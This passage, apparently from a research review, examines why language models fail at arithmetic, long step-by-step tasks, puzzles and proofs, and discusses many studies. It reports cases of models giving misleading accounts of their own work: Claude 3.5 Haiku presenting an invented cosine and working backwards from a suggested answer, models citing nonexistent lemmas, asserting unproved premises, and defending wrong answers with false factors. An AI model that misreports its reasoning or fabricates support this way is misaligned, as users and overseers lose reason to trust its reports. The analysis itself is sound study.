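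In the cosine example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. One way to do this is to subtract 3,727 full turns of 2π, which leaves about 5.568, whose cosine is 0.755. Multiplying that by 5 and rounding down gives 3. The model gave a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model. When a prompt included 4 as a suggested answer, the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

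The tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a model, so it could have missed a calculation. But it did detect one when the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which makes it less likely that the method missed one entirely for the cosine. The case with the suggested answer is more convincing because the researchers could see where the 0.8 came from. These results don't settle whether such a false account is dishonest.

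Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku did no calculation, it may have known how to reduce a large angle and approximate its cosine, but had no room to do so before writing the number. Researchers could test this by having it write out each step. If it then got the cosine right, the original error would have come from failing to carry out the procedure rather than not knowing it.

When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong sum for two numbers it had to recall, its activations contained both numbers but hardly any trace of the right total, so these errors fall between the two cases. The model may have added the numbers incorrectly or never added them. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the wrong answer depended on both numbers, for example by changing one inside the model and seeing whether the answer changed by the same amount.

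A similar check can be done using only the model's answers. Changing 23,423 to 23,424 raises the cosine from 0.755 to 0.960. A model with a slightly inaccurate method should give a clearly higher answer for 23,424, and its answers should keep following the true values over many such changes. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a model that is making up plausible decimals.

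## Long calculations and accumulating slips

Writing out its work lets a model take as many steps as it needs, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model can follow a sound method correctly for many steps and still get the wrong answer because of one slip.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, it gets H steps in a row right with probability pᴴ. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set pᴴ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

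H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Let H be the number of steps at which a model's chance of having made no errors falls to 50%, assuming errors are independent. H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can do calculations about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right score almost the same on one-step questions. If those rates stayed constant over a calculation of 500 steps, the first model would succeed less than 1% of the time and the second 61% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to make this point, but when they tested real models, they found that the error rate does not stay constant.

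### Keeping a running total

*Execution* means carrying out a known plan, as opposed to finding one. To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote down the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the first two totals are 88 and 57. The prompt contained all the facts, and the words supplied in each turn determined which numbers to add.

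The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the share of runs without any mistake fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

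When the researchers tested each part of the task separately, the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers with close to perfect accuracy over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Some recorded errors were correct sums. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote something like "39 + 51 = 90" instead of just the total, and the researchers counted this as a mistake because they had forbidden written working.

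### Errors that follow earlier errors

A model might get worse as it goes on because the text it has to read gets longer and because that text comes to contain its own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so starting from a wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

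The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so after many wrong totals they may well produce another.

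Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which write long working before each answer, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their working did not refer back to those answers. Asking for written working was not enough for Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their steps but still did worse after planted errors. Deleting old turns from the prompt helped non-thinking models.

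When a model works without thinking, a mistake at turn 100 is weak evidence that it can't do the step, because it might have got the step right if it had made fewer errors earlier on.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 figures, and all four companies have since released stronger models. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about one in 540. Both models would then be more than 99.8% accurate per step, even though GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long.

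"Steps" is a slightly loose term here, because a transformer can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore tried chains of matrix multiplications, which probably have no such shortcut. Even the largest models tested could not multiply two small matrices without written working, but they did much better with it.

### A formula with two parameters

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, instead attribute falling accuracy on long tasks to small errors in attention. Each step of a long addition needs only a few digits, which the model has to pick out from the rest of the text. If its attention is slightly inaccurate, irrelevant tokens also have some influence. The same inaccuracy applies to token after token, so its effects tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The model writes a wrong token when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.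 Wen and colleagues' account of carries is similar, with noise pushing an estimate past a whole number.

Raju and Netrapalli assume that the typical size of the largest error in an answer grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The accuracy, a, is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Put another way, a is the probability that q squared standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²). If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

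a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

This curve has a different shape from the one for a constant error rate. Suppose r is 0.0001, and choose the constant rate so that the two agree at length 100:

| Length | Two-parameter formula, q = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

As calculations get longer, accuracy stays near 100% at first and then drops steeply. The model's method is the same throughout, but someone who tested only lengths 20 and 200 might think it had lost the ability somewhere in between.

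Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking turned on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding binary numbers and multiplying 7,869 by numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted well in most cases, and better than a constant error rate did.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with length. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. So they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and instructed the model to split each number into digits and process them in a fixed way. The formula fitted again with this prompt.

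This suggests that the model had been switching methods. However, nobody observed it doing so, and the new prompt also changed other things, such as how much the model wrote. If the model was switching, a single error rate for "addition" would average over several procedures of differing reliability.

A good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves, and a version in which the error grows with the square root of the length fitted about as well. A direct test of the mechanism is more persuasive. If models go wrong by attending to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and then multiply the polynomials. Flash was more accurate with this prompt than either Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the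 ordinary prompt. The powers of x may help the model line up digits, as index hints did for small networks.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument about long calculations concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

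In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on this puzzle with five disks, but that it and other reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight and soon got nothing right. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more working, but they began to write less as they neared the point where they failed completely. Surprisingly, putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding solutions.

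*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the test. A full list of moves is very long, and models sometimes stopped early, saying they did so to save space. But by Lawsen's estimate, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for solutions with 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Stopping early also can't explain an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, long before space ran out.

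In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still failed with about eight or more disks, so the length of the answers did not fully explain the failures.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a failure by Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, then tried to move disk 5 from peg A to peg C. Disk 5 makes that move at step 16 of the shortest solution, so it was no longer on peg A. The model then wrote 40 more moves, many of them invalid, and ended after move 63 with a statement that it had finished. Seven disks need 127 moves, and six need 63. This looks more like losing track of the position than not knowing the rules.

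Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the test puzzles were impossible, is clearly right. Shojaee and colleagues had also used a river-crossing puzzle in which actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this puzzle has no solution. The original study counted every answer to these versions as a failure, so a model would have got no credit for correctly saying the puzzle was impossible. The researchers later removed these cases and replied that models mostly failed even with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 crossings.

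Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on solvable versions of the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. In the larger boat, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one return. The model could evidently carry out a long series of steps if they were simple and repetitive.

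### Why the algorithm did not help

Giving the models a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, as it should have if they had lacked one. This suggests that they already had the method and failed to carry it out. Lawsen provides some support for this. When asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several of the models nearly always wrote a correct one, although there were few trials. The models may have recalled the program, since such programs are common in textbooks and online, but they still had a complete method that a computer could run.

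Shojaee and colleagues reply that the same thing happened with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm they supplied tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

To make execution easier to isolate, Raju and Netrapalli asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not work. They also gave a simple rule for which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. For example, move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves, and the two-parameter formula fitted the collapse.

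A constant error rate would not produce such a steep fall. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stayed constant. The two-parameter formula with q set to 2 gives about 4%. Independent slips alone therefore do not explain the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed, but it could happen without a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

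Neither calculation explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The early moves are much the same in both cases, so the model may have approached the larger puzzle differently or given it less effort.

### Doing each step separately

If a model can make each move but fails in long runs, splitting up the run should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system made fresh calls to a model with only the information needed for that move, and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as a wrong format. It kept sampling answers until one move led every other by a set number of votes.

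If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and a lead of four reduces it to about one in a hundred million. Fairly small models without reasoning were enough for the system to complete all the moves without an error.

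These models could clearly make a single move. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model could run the whole procedure itself, because the surrounding program split up the task, stored the position and counted the votes.

Voting also works only if the right move is the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave newer models the best strategy for both puzzles and measured the error rate at every step. For o4-mini on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, no step had an error rate above 8%. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps in the larger puzzles wrong more than half the time. At those steps, adding votes makes the wrong move more likely to win. Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces on each side, but with 12 on each side, its success rate with voting was only 16%.

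The model makes the same mistakes on these hard steps again and again, so they are not slips in the ordinary sense. They don't seem to show a lack of ability either, because accuracy on the hardest steps improved when Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves instead of one. Their full method uses these longer answers to settle disagreements, and it let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, where voting on single moves had failed. Different models also had different hard steps. It may be best to call these mistakes access failures, since the model could find the right move in one setting but usually not in another.

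### Stating a method and carrying it out

Models often explain a method correctly and then fail to follow it. Zhang (2025) calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" in *Comprehension Without Competence* and argues that knowledge of how to do a calculation and the ability to do it lie in separate parts of a model, with no reliable connection between them.

Zhang's main test used multiplication, without tools. Asked for the answer directly, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash got none of the five-digit problems right, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 10.5%. None of the three got a ten-digit problem right. Zhang then gave them a correct breakdown of each problem into partial products, followed by a final addition:

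| With the steps supplied | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits: correct answers | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Ten digits: correct answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten digits: accuracy on individual steps | 76–100% | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Ten digits: failures in the final addition | 18 of 21 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The five-digit multiplication results count against Zhang's own theory. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 10.5% to 100% when it was given the steps, so instructions can guide what a model does. The model could also write such steps itself, so its failures on direct questions were not due to ignorance of long multiplication.

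With ten digits, nearly all the failures came at the final addition, which presumably involved about ten numbers, some with around 20 digits. Kasliwal's tiny models also failed when they had to add many partial products at once. The natural next test would be to have the models add two numbers at a time and write down each subtotal. If that worked, the steps in the supplied procedure were too large. Zhang expects smaller steps to cause new errors, and they might, but the experiment does not show that they would cause enough errors to make the answer wrong.

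Zhang's other evidence is weak. In Llama 2, explanations of arithmetic and worked sums produced clearly separate groups of activations, but these are different kinds of text, and a model could represent them differently and still use one to guide the other. Zhang also argues that a single forward pass cannot multiply exactly, but the argument relies on the false claim that multiplication is outside TC⁰.

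A model that can state a method may still be unable to carry it out. It may have memorized the explanation, and a step that takes one line to describe, such as "add the results", can be the hardest one to do. But a correct statement is evidence that the model has some information about how to find the right answer, and it gives the model steps to follow. If the model can do each step reliably when asked for it alone, failure on the whole calculation is a performance failure. If it keeps failing at one step, even after someone breaks that step down further, it is missing part of the procedure.

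## Proof errors, from missing ideas to false steps

Finding a proof takes more than knowing the axioms and the rules of logic, whereas anyone who can add two digits and a carry knows all they need for a sum of any length.

In principle, a model that can check proofs already has a procedure for finding them, which is to write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof. This will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it is uselessly slow. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and most interesting proofs are longer than that. The model may lack a good way to search, and it is often unclear whether to call that a missing procedure or a performance failure.

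Unlike a sum, a proof can also fail by resting on a false lemma (an intermediate claim), containing a step that doesn't follow, proving the wrong statement, or citing a theorem that nobody has proved.

### One flawed proof, five diagnoses

At any party of two or more people, at least two of them have the same number of friends there, assuming that friendship is mutual. Suppose a model gives this proof:

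> Let n be the number of people. Each person has between 0 and n − 1 friends at the party. There are fewer possible numbers of friends than people, so two people must have the same number.

The theorem is true, but the last sentence is wrong, because there are n whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, as many as there are people. A correct proof also needs the idea that 0 and n − 1 can't both occur at the same party, because if someone is friends with everybody, nobody has zero friends. That leaves at most n − 1 possible numbers for n people.

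The same three sentences fit at least five accounts of what went wrong:

| Diagnosis | What happened | Help that should repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Missing idea | The model did not notice that 0 and n − 1 exclude each other | A hint to compare the most and least popular guests |
| False lemma | It consistently takes 0 to n − 1 to be only n − 1 numbers | A correction of the count |
| Slip | It can count them but miscounted this time | Another attempt |
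| Unjustified leap | It had the right reason and left it out | A request to justify the last sentence |
| Wrong target | It proved the easier case in which everyone has a friend | A reminder that some guests may have none |

If the model had credited its claim to a nonexistent "friendship counting theorem", a grader might add "invented citation" to the list. We can't tell from the text alone which account is right, but the experiments suggested in the last column could show it.

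### Counting errors in olympiad proofs

The largest of the recent error counts comes from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*. They gave ten models 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. Each model tried each problem four times, and 2,945 of the 4,000 proofs fell short of full marks. Their main faults were as follows:

| Main fault | Share of the failed proofs |
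|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 41.2% |
| Wrong target | 20.0% |
| Bad format, or no score | 11.0% |
| False lemma | 9.8% |
| Faulty induction | 6.9% |
| Unjustified leap | 4.9% |
| Some cases left out | 3.9% |
| Other mistakes in the mathematics | 2.4% |

A "core mechanism" is the central idea of a proof, such as a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. Faulty induction means that the model made an error in either the starting case or the step that extends a result from one case to the next.

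These labels are less reliable than the percentages suggest. A language model scored the proofs against a marking guide, and Zhang and colleagues then assigned one main fault to each critique, but they do not say whether people or a model chose the labels. They audited 50 of the scores by hand, accepting 45, calling four debatable and rejecting one. This audit did not cover the labels, so it does not show how often a second grader would choose the same one, and the party proof suggests that graders could easily disagree.

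The shares change little with the strength of the model. GPT-5.5 fell short on 174 of its 400 proofs and Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, on 363, but a missing core mechanism was the main stated fault in about half of each model's failures. Across all its proofs, GPT-5.5 found the mechanism more often.

A model may be able to find a mechanism that is missing from one of its proofs. On the 50 problems that also asked for an explicit construction, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 68% but succeeded all four times on only 42%. So on about a quarter of these problems, it failed in some attempts and produced a full solution in others. A grader could correctly label one of those failed proofs "missing core mechanism", but the label would misleadingly suggest that the model can't find the mechanism.

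### Proofs that a computer checks

When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks every line, which leaves little room to dispute whether a step follows. Lean proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a large library of proved theorems. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on proving 200 theorems of mathematical analysis in Lean, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. No model did better than GPT-5.5, which proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones with eight attempts at each.

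The researchers used the checker's messages and their own reading to classify a sample of failures from three models. The two most common faults were relying on Mathlib theorems that don't exist or have different names, and leaving proofs unfinished. Models sometimes inserted "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument.

The checker shows which line fails, but not why the model wrote it. It gives the same "unknown identifier" message when the model invents a theorem, which may reflect a mistake about mathematics, and when the model leaves out part of a real theorem's name, which reflects a mistake about the library.

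Changing the format helps to separate the two. When Pu and colleagues asked for ordinary written proofs of the same theorems, GLM-5.1 correctly proved 90 of the 100 undergraduate theorems and 75 of the doctoral ones in a single attempt, according to GPT-5.5's grading. In Lean, it proved one undergraduate theorem and no doctoral ones in 32 attempts at each. Many of these theorems are standard exercises, so the model may have remembered some proofs, but it clearly had much more of the mathematics than its Lean score suggests. It could not reliably write that mathematics in Lean. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced fewer correct written proofs (85 and 66) but proved more theorems in Lean (seven and two).

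Other studies of formal proofs have similar findings. *MathAdv* (2026) reports that many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but then skip a step, use an unsuitable command or cite a nonexistent lemma. Search tools don't always help, since in *FormalProofBench* (2026) some models repeatedly searched for lemmas that don't exist.

### Research problems and smuggled premises

In *First Proof* (2026), a group of mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. The strongest public models of early 2026 failed on nearly all of them. They mostly didn't admit defeat, but wrote long, confident proofs that were wrong. In June 2026, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the mathematicians' accounts of these failures into four kinds:

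- **Citation fabrication.** The model cites a paper or lemma that does not exist.
- **Premise smuggling.** It asserts a substantial claim as background knowledge, without a proof or a citation.
- **Silent reformulation.** It solves a related but easier problem.
- **Local-to-global gap.** It gets each part of a construction right but never checks that the parts fit together.

The clearest case of premise smuggling comes from a question about whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The two measures are not equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Flash asserted that one of them was equivalent to a simpler measure, calling this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but that is false in three dimensions, the case the question was about. The rest of the argument followed correctly from this premise, so checking each inference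 would not have exposed the error.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, covering three of the ten questions. None was right, and all eight contained a smuggled premise. An automatic search loosely matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers and left six unresolved, but no citation was confirmed as invented. One person did the whole audit, and they chose these three questions because the original accounts already linked them to smuggled premises or invented citations. The result shows that premise smuggling happens and that checking citations won't catch it, but it provides little evidence of how common it is.

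Experts saw something similar in stronger systems when they reviewed 39 solutions to ten new research problems for *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The systems tended to work through routine parts in great detail and rush the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the result. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem.

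A premise that a model introduces without justification could come from a false belief, in which case the model would presumably make the same claim in other settings. Or the model may have been unable to fill a gap in the proof and produced the kind of sentence that usually appears there. Asking the model about the premise on its own would be a first step toward distinguishing the two.

### Supplying the missing idea

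In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026) gave four models 35 olympiad problems from 2026, with three runs per problem and up to 200,000 tokens per run. In one condition, the prompt included a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. For the party problem, the sketch might be "show that 0 and n − 1 cannot both occur, then count the remaining values". In another condition, the sketch was for a different problem in the same field. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs. In 48 of 50 cases, a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on whether the model had solved the problem.

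| Runs solved, out of 105 | No sketch | Wrong sketch | Right sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 77 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 38 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 | 41 | 73 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 | 13 | 48 |

GPT-5.5 failed 22 runs without a sketch and only one with the right sketch. Twenty-five words can't contain an olympiad proof, so GPT-5.5 could evidently do almost all of the remaining work once it had the idea. The wrong sketches didn't help any of the models, which rules out extra text or encouragement as the explanation. In a further test with three of the models, a sketch of a different valid proof worked about as well as the original.

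For Claude Opus 4.8, the right sketch removed only about half of the failures. Many of the others occurred because the runs were too short. On a larger set of 57 problems, it succeeded in 113 of 171 runs with a sketch, and in 153 when it could continue for up to eight times as long. The 40 extra successes point to performance failures, since Opus already had the strategy and needed more computation to turn it into a proof.

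Hasan and colleagues combine the two stages in a formula. Suppose the model has probability α of finding a workable strategy in each block of 200,000 tokens, if it hasn't found one already. Let ε(j) be the probability that it completes the proof within j blocks of finding the strategy, counting the block in which it found it. The probability of a finished proof within K blocks is then

s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

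Each term covers the case where the model finds the strategy in block k and has the remaining blocks to complete the proof. Suppose α is 0.2, and the model completes half of its proofs in the block where it finds the strategy and the rest in the next. It then succeeds 10% of the time within one block and 28% within two. Someone who saw only the 10% and treated the second block as a fresh attempt would predict 19%.

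For Opus 4.8, estimating the two stages separately cut the typical error in predicting results for long, unaided runs from about seven solved runs out of 171 to about three. It did not help for GPT-5.5, which is expected because that model nearly always finishes within a block of getting the idea. The formula predicts success rates and does not describe what happens inside the models, but it shows that two models with the same score on short runs can have different problems.

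### Unknown, or known and not found

The sketch shows that a model lacked the idea in a particular run, but not whether it could have found the idea itself. Olympiad strategies are mostly new combinations of standard tools. A model that can complete a proof from a 25-word sketch must already know how to use the tools involved, so it probably lacked the choice of tools and the way to combine them. Whether it could have found these itself depends on how well it can search for them.

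More search finds some of these ideas. In one set of trials, 35% of Muse Spark's individual attempts succeeded within the first block. With four separate attempts of two blocks each, at least one succeeded in 93 of 171 trials (54%). A user would still need a way to pick out the correct proof.

A hint is far more efficient. Hasan and colleagues took runs that had no valid proof after three blocks and continued them for one more, with or without a sketch. GPT-5.4 solved 8 of 45 without the sketch and 29 with it, while Opus 4.8 solved 3 of 48 without it and 20 with it. In the 11 runs solved without a sketch, the models could clearly find the idea themselves. In the others, they might have found it after ten more blocks or never.

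Muse Spark's results show that earlier failed work can also hinder later attempts. It solved 17 of 71 such runs when the sketch came late, but 34 when it had the sketch from the start, even with only one block in total. Similarly, planted mistakes in the running-total experiments made later steps less accurate. Some of Muse Spark's failures with the late sketch were presumably access failures, since it could use the same idea in a fresh attempt.

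Older models did badly when asked only for the idea behind a proof. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, run without extended thinking, mostly offered vague directions and missed the central techniques. This is only modest evidence of ignorance, because a model may need to write out long working to find the right technique.

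### When the missing piece doesn't help

If a label correctly identifies the cause of a failure, supplying what was missing should usually fix it. In *EternalMath*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built questions with definite answers from recent research papers, and GPT-5.2 got 49.4% of them right. They attributed 18.3% of errors to gaps in knowledge and 10.6% to calculation. If those shares are right for GPT-5.2, filling every knowledge gap should have raised its accuracy by about nine percentage points, and eliminating calculation errors should have raised it by about five.

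The actual gains were smaller. Letting GPT-5.2 run code raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, to 51.6%. Putting the relevant theorems and definitions in the prompt improved models' results only slightly. Perhaps the classification was wrong, or perhaps the models had other problems that would have stopped them anyway. For example, a model that doesn't know a theorem may also be unable to use it.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write a list of intermediate goals for each problem. Qwen3-8B had failed 38 problems from an American competition. Given the list for each problem, it solved 17 of them within eight attempts, compared with five when given a list from another problem. The researchers also tested six models on a separate set of 354 problems. In 33% to 48% of cases, a model could reach every intermediate goal on its own but failed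 the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers.

Much of this apparent failure to combine known steps has more mundane causes. A review by another language model attributed 22% to 29% of these cases to grading or format errors. The researchers also retested 18 cases that they had judged to be genuine, and Qwen3-8B solved 16 of them at least once when given all the intermediate answers. (The original failures came from a different model of the same size.) Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers. At least one failure looks genuine, because Qwen3-8B reached both intermediate goals in all eight attempts but failed the full problem eight times when given both answers. The set also makes such failures look more common than they are, because the researchers selected problems that a small model had failed as a whole but could solve in parts.

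Poor hints can cause failures. In one example from *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), o3-mini began with a sound approach, but when its prompt included an irrelevant theorem, it dropped that approach and misapplied the theorem. So when a hint doesn't help, the model may have been unable to use it, or the hint may have been bad.

Experiments in which hints succeed also need a control. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a model proved 26.4% of a set of problems directly and another 23.8% when given suggested lemmas. The second stage also gave the model more attempts, so some of the extra proofs might have come from trying again.

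### What later successes show

Gemini Deep Think and DeepSeekMath-V2 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough to reach gold-medal standard. Both failed the last problem, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave a version of this problem to the ten models they tested, and none solved it in 40 attempts. None of the ten earned full marks on problem 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad either.

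Results on research problems were improving at the same time. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) lists several open problems that people solved in late 2025 with help from language models, though experts had to discard bad attempts and fill in missing steps. By late 2026, models had proved long-standing open conjectures. The third First Proof test, released that October, again used ten unpublished research problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and that ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates calls to language models, solved nine. The other three systems solved four, three and none. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling these scores with those of the second test, because both the problems and the marking had changed.

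These successes show that at least some language models can find new proofs. They are much weaker evidence about whether the earlier models failed because of ignorance or faulty computation, since GPT-6 Astra was trained differently from the models of early 2026 and had web search in the October test.

The second First Proof test is a slightly closer comparison. Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers gave them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any. A few weeks later, four systems had up to 24 hours for the set, and at least one earned a passing grade on each of seven problems. Three of the four were programs that called publicly available models, so part of the improvement probably came from more search and checking. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not in the earlier trial, so new abilities may also explain some of it.

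To find out why a 2025 model failed the tiling problem, someone would have to give that same model the idea and test it again.

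## Wrong answers that the same model can recognise

A model that writes a bad proof may be able to point out the mistake when shown the proof again. If it can, ignorance looks like a poor explanation for the error, though how poor depends on exactly what the model recognised and how much the second question helped it.

### False factors for prime numbers

The best-known example is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 500 prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 as prime. GPT-4 got 374 wrong and defended its answers with false factors, claiming for instance that 9677 is 13 × 745, which is really 9685. The researchers then asked in a new session whether the number was divisible by each factor. GPT-4 rejected its own factors in 346 of the 374 cases (93%), and ChatGPT did so in 125 of its 339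 (37%).

Zhang and colleagues call such claims *snowballed hallucinations*. Both models nearly always began their reply with "Yes" or "No", so they had to decide on an answer in a single forward pass. After "No", a pair of factors was the natural continuation. Prompting the models to think step by step cut GPT-4's errors from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2.

The test's weakness, though, is that it included no composite numbers, so "No" was the right answer to every question about a factor. A model that always said "No" would fail the whole primality test and then appear to recognise all of its mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) report in a longer version of the paper that GPT-4 came close to doing this in a later rerun. It got 494 of the 500 primes wrong and rejected its factors in 478 of those cases. The step-by-step result has the opposite problem, because a model that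 always concluded "Yes" would get a perfect score.

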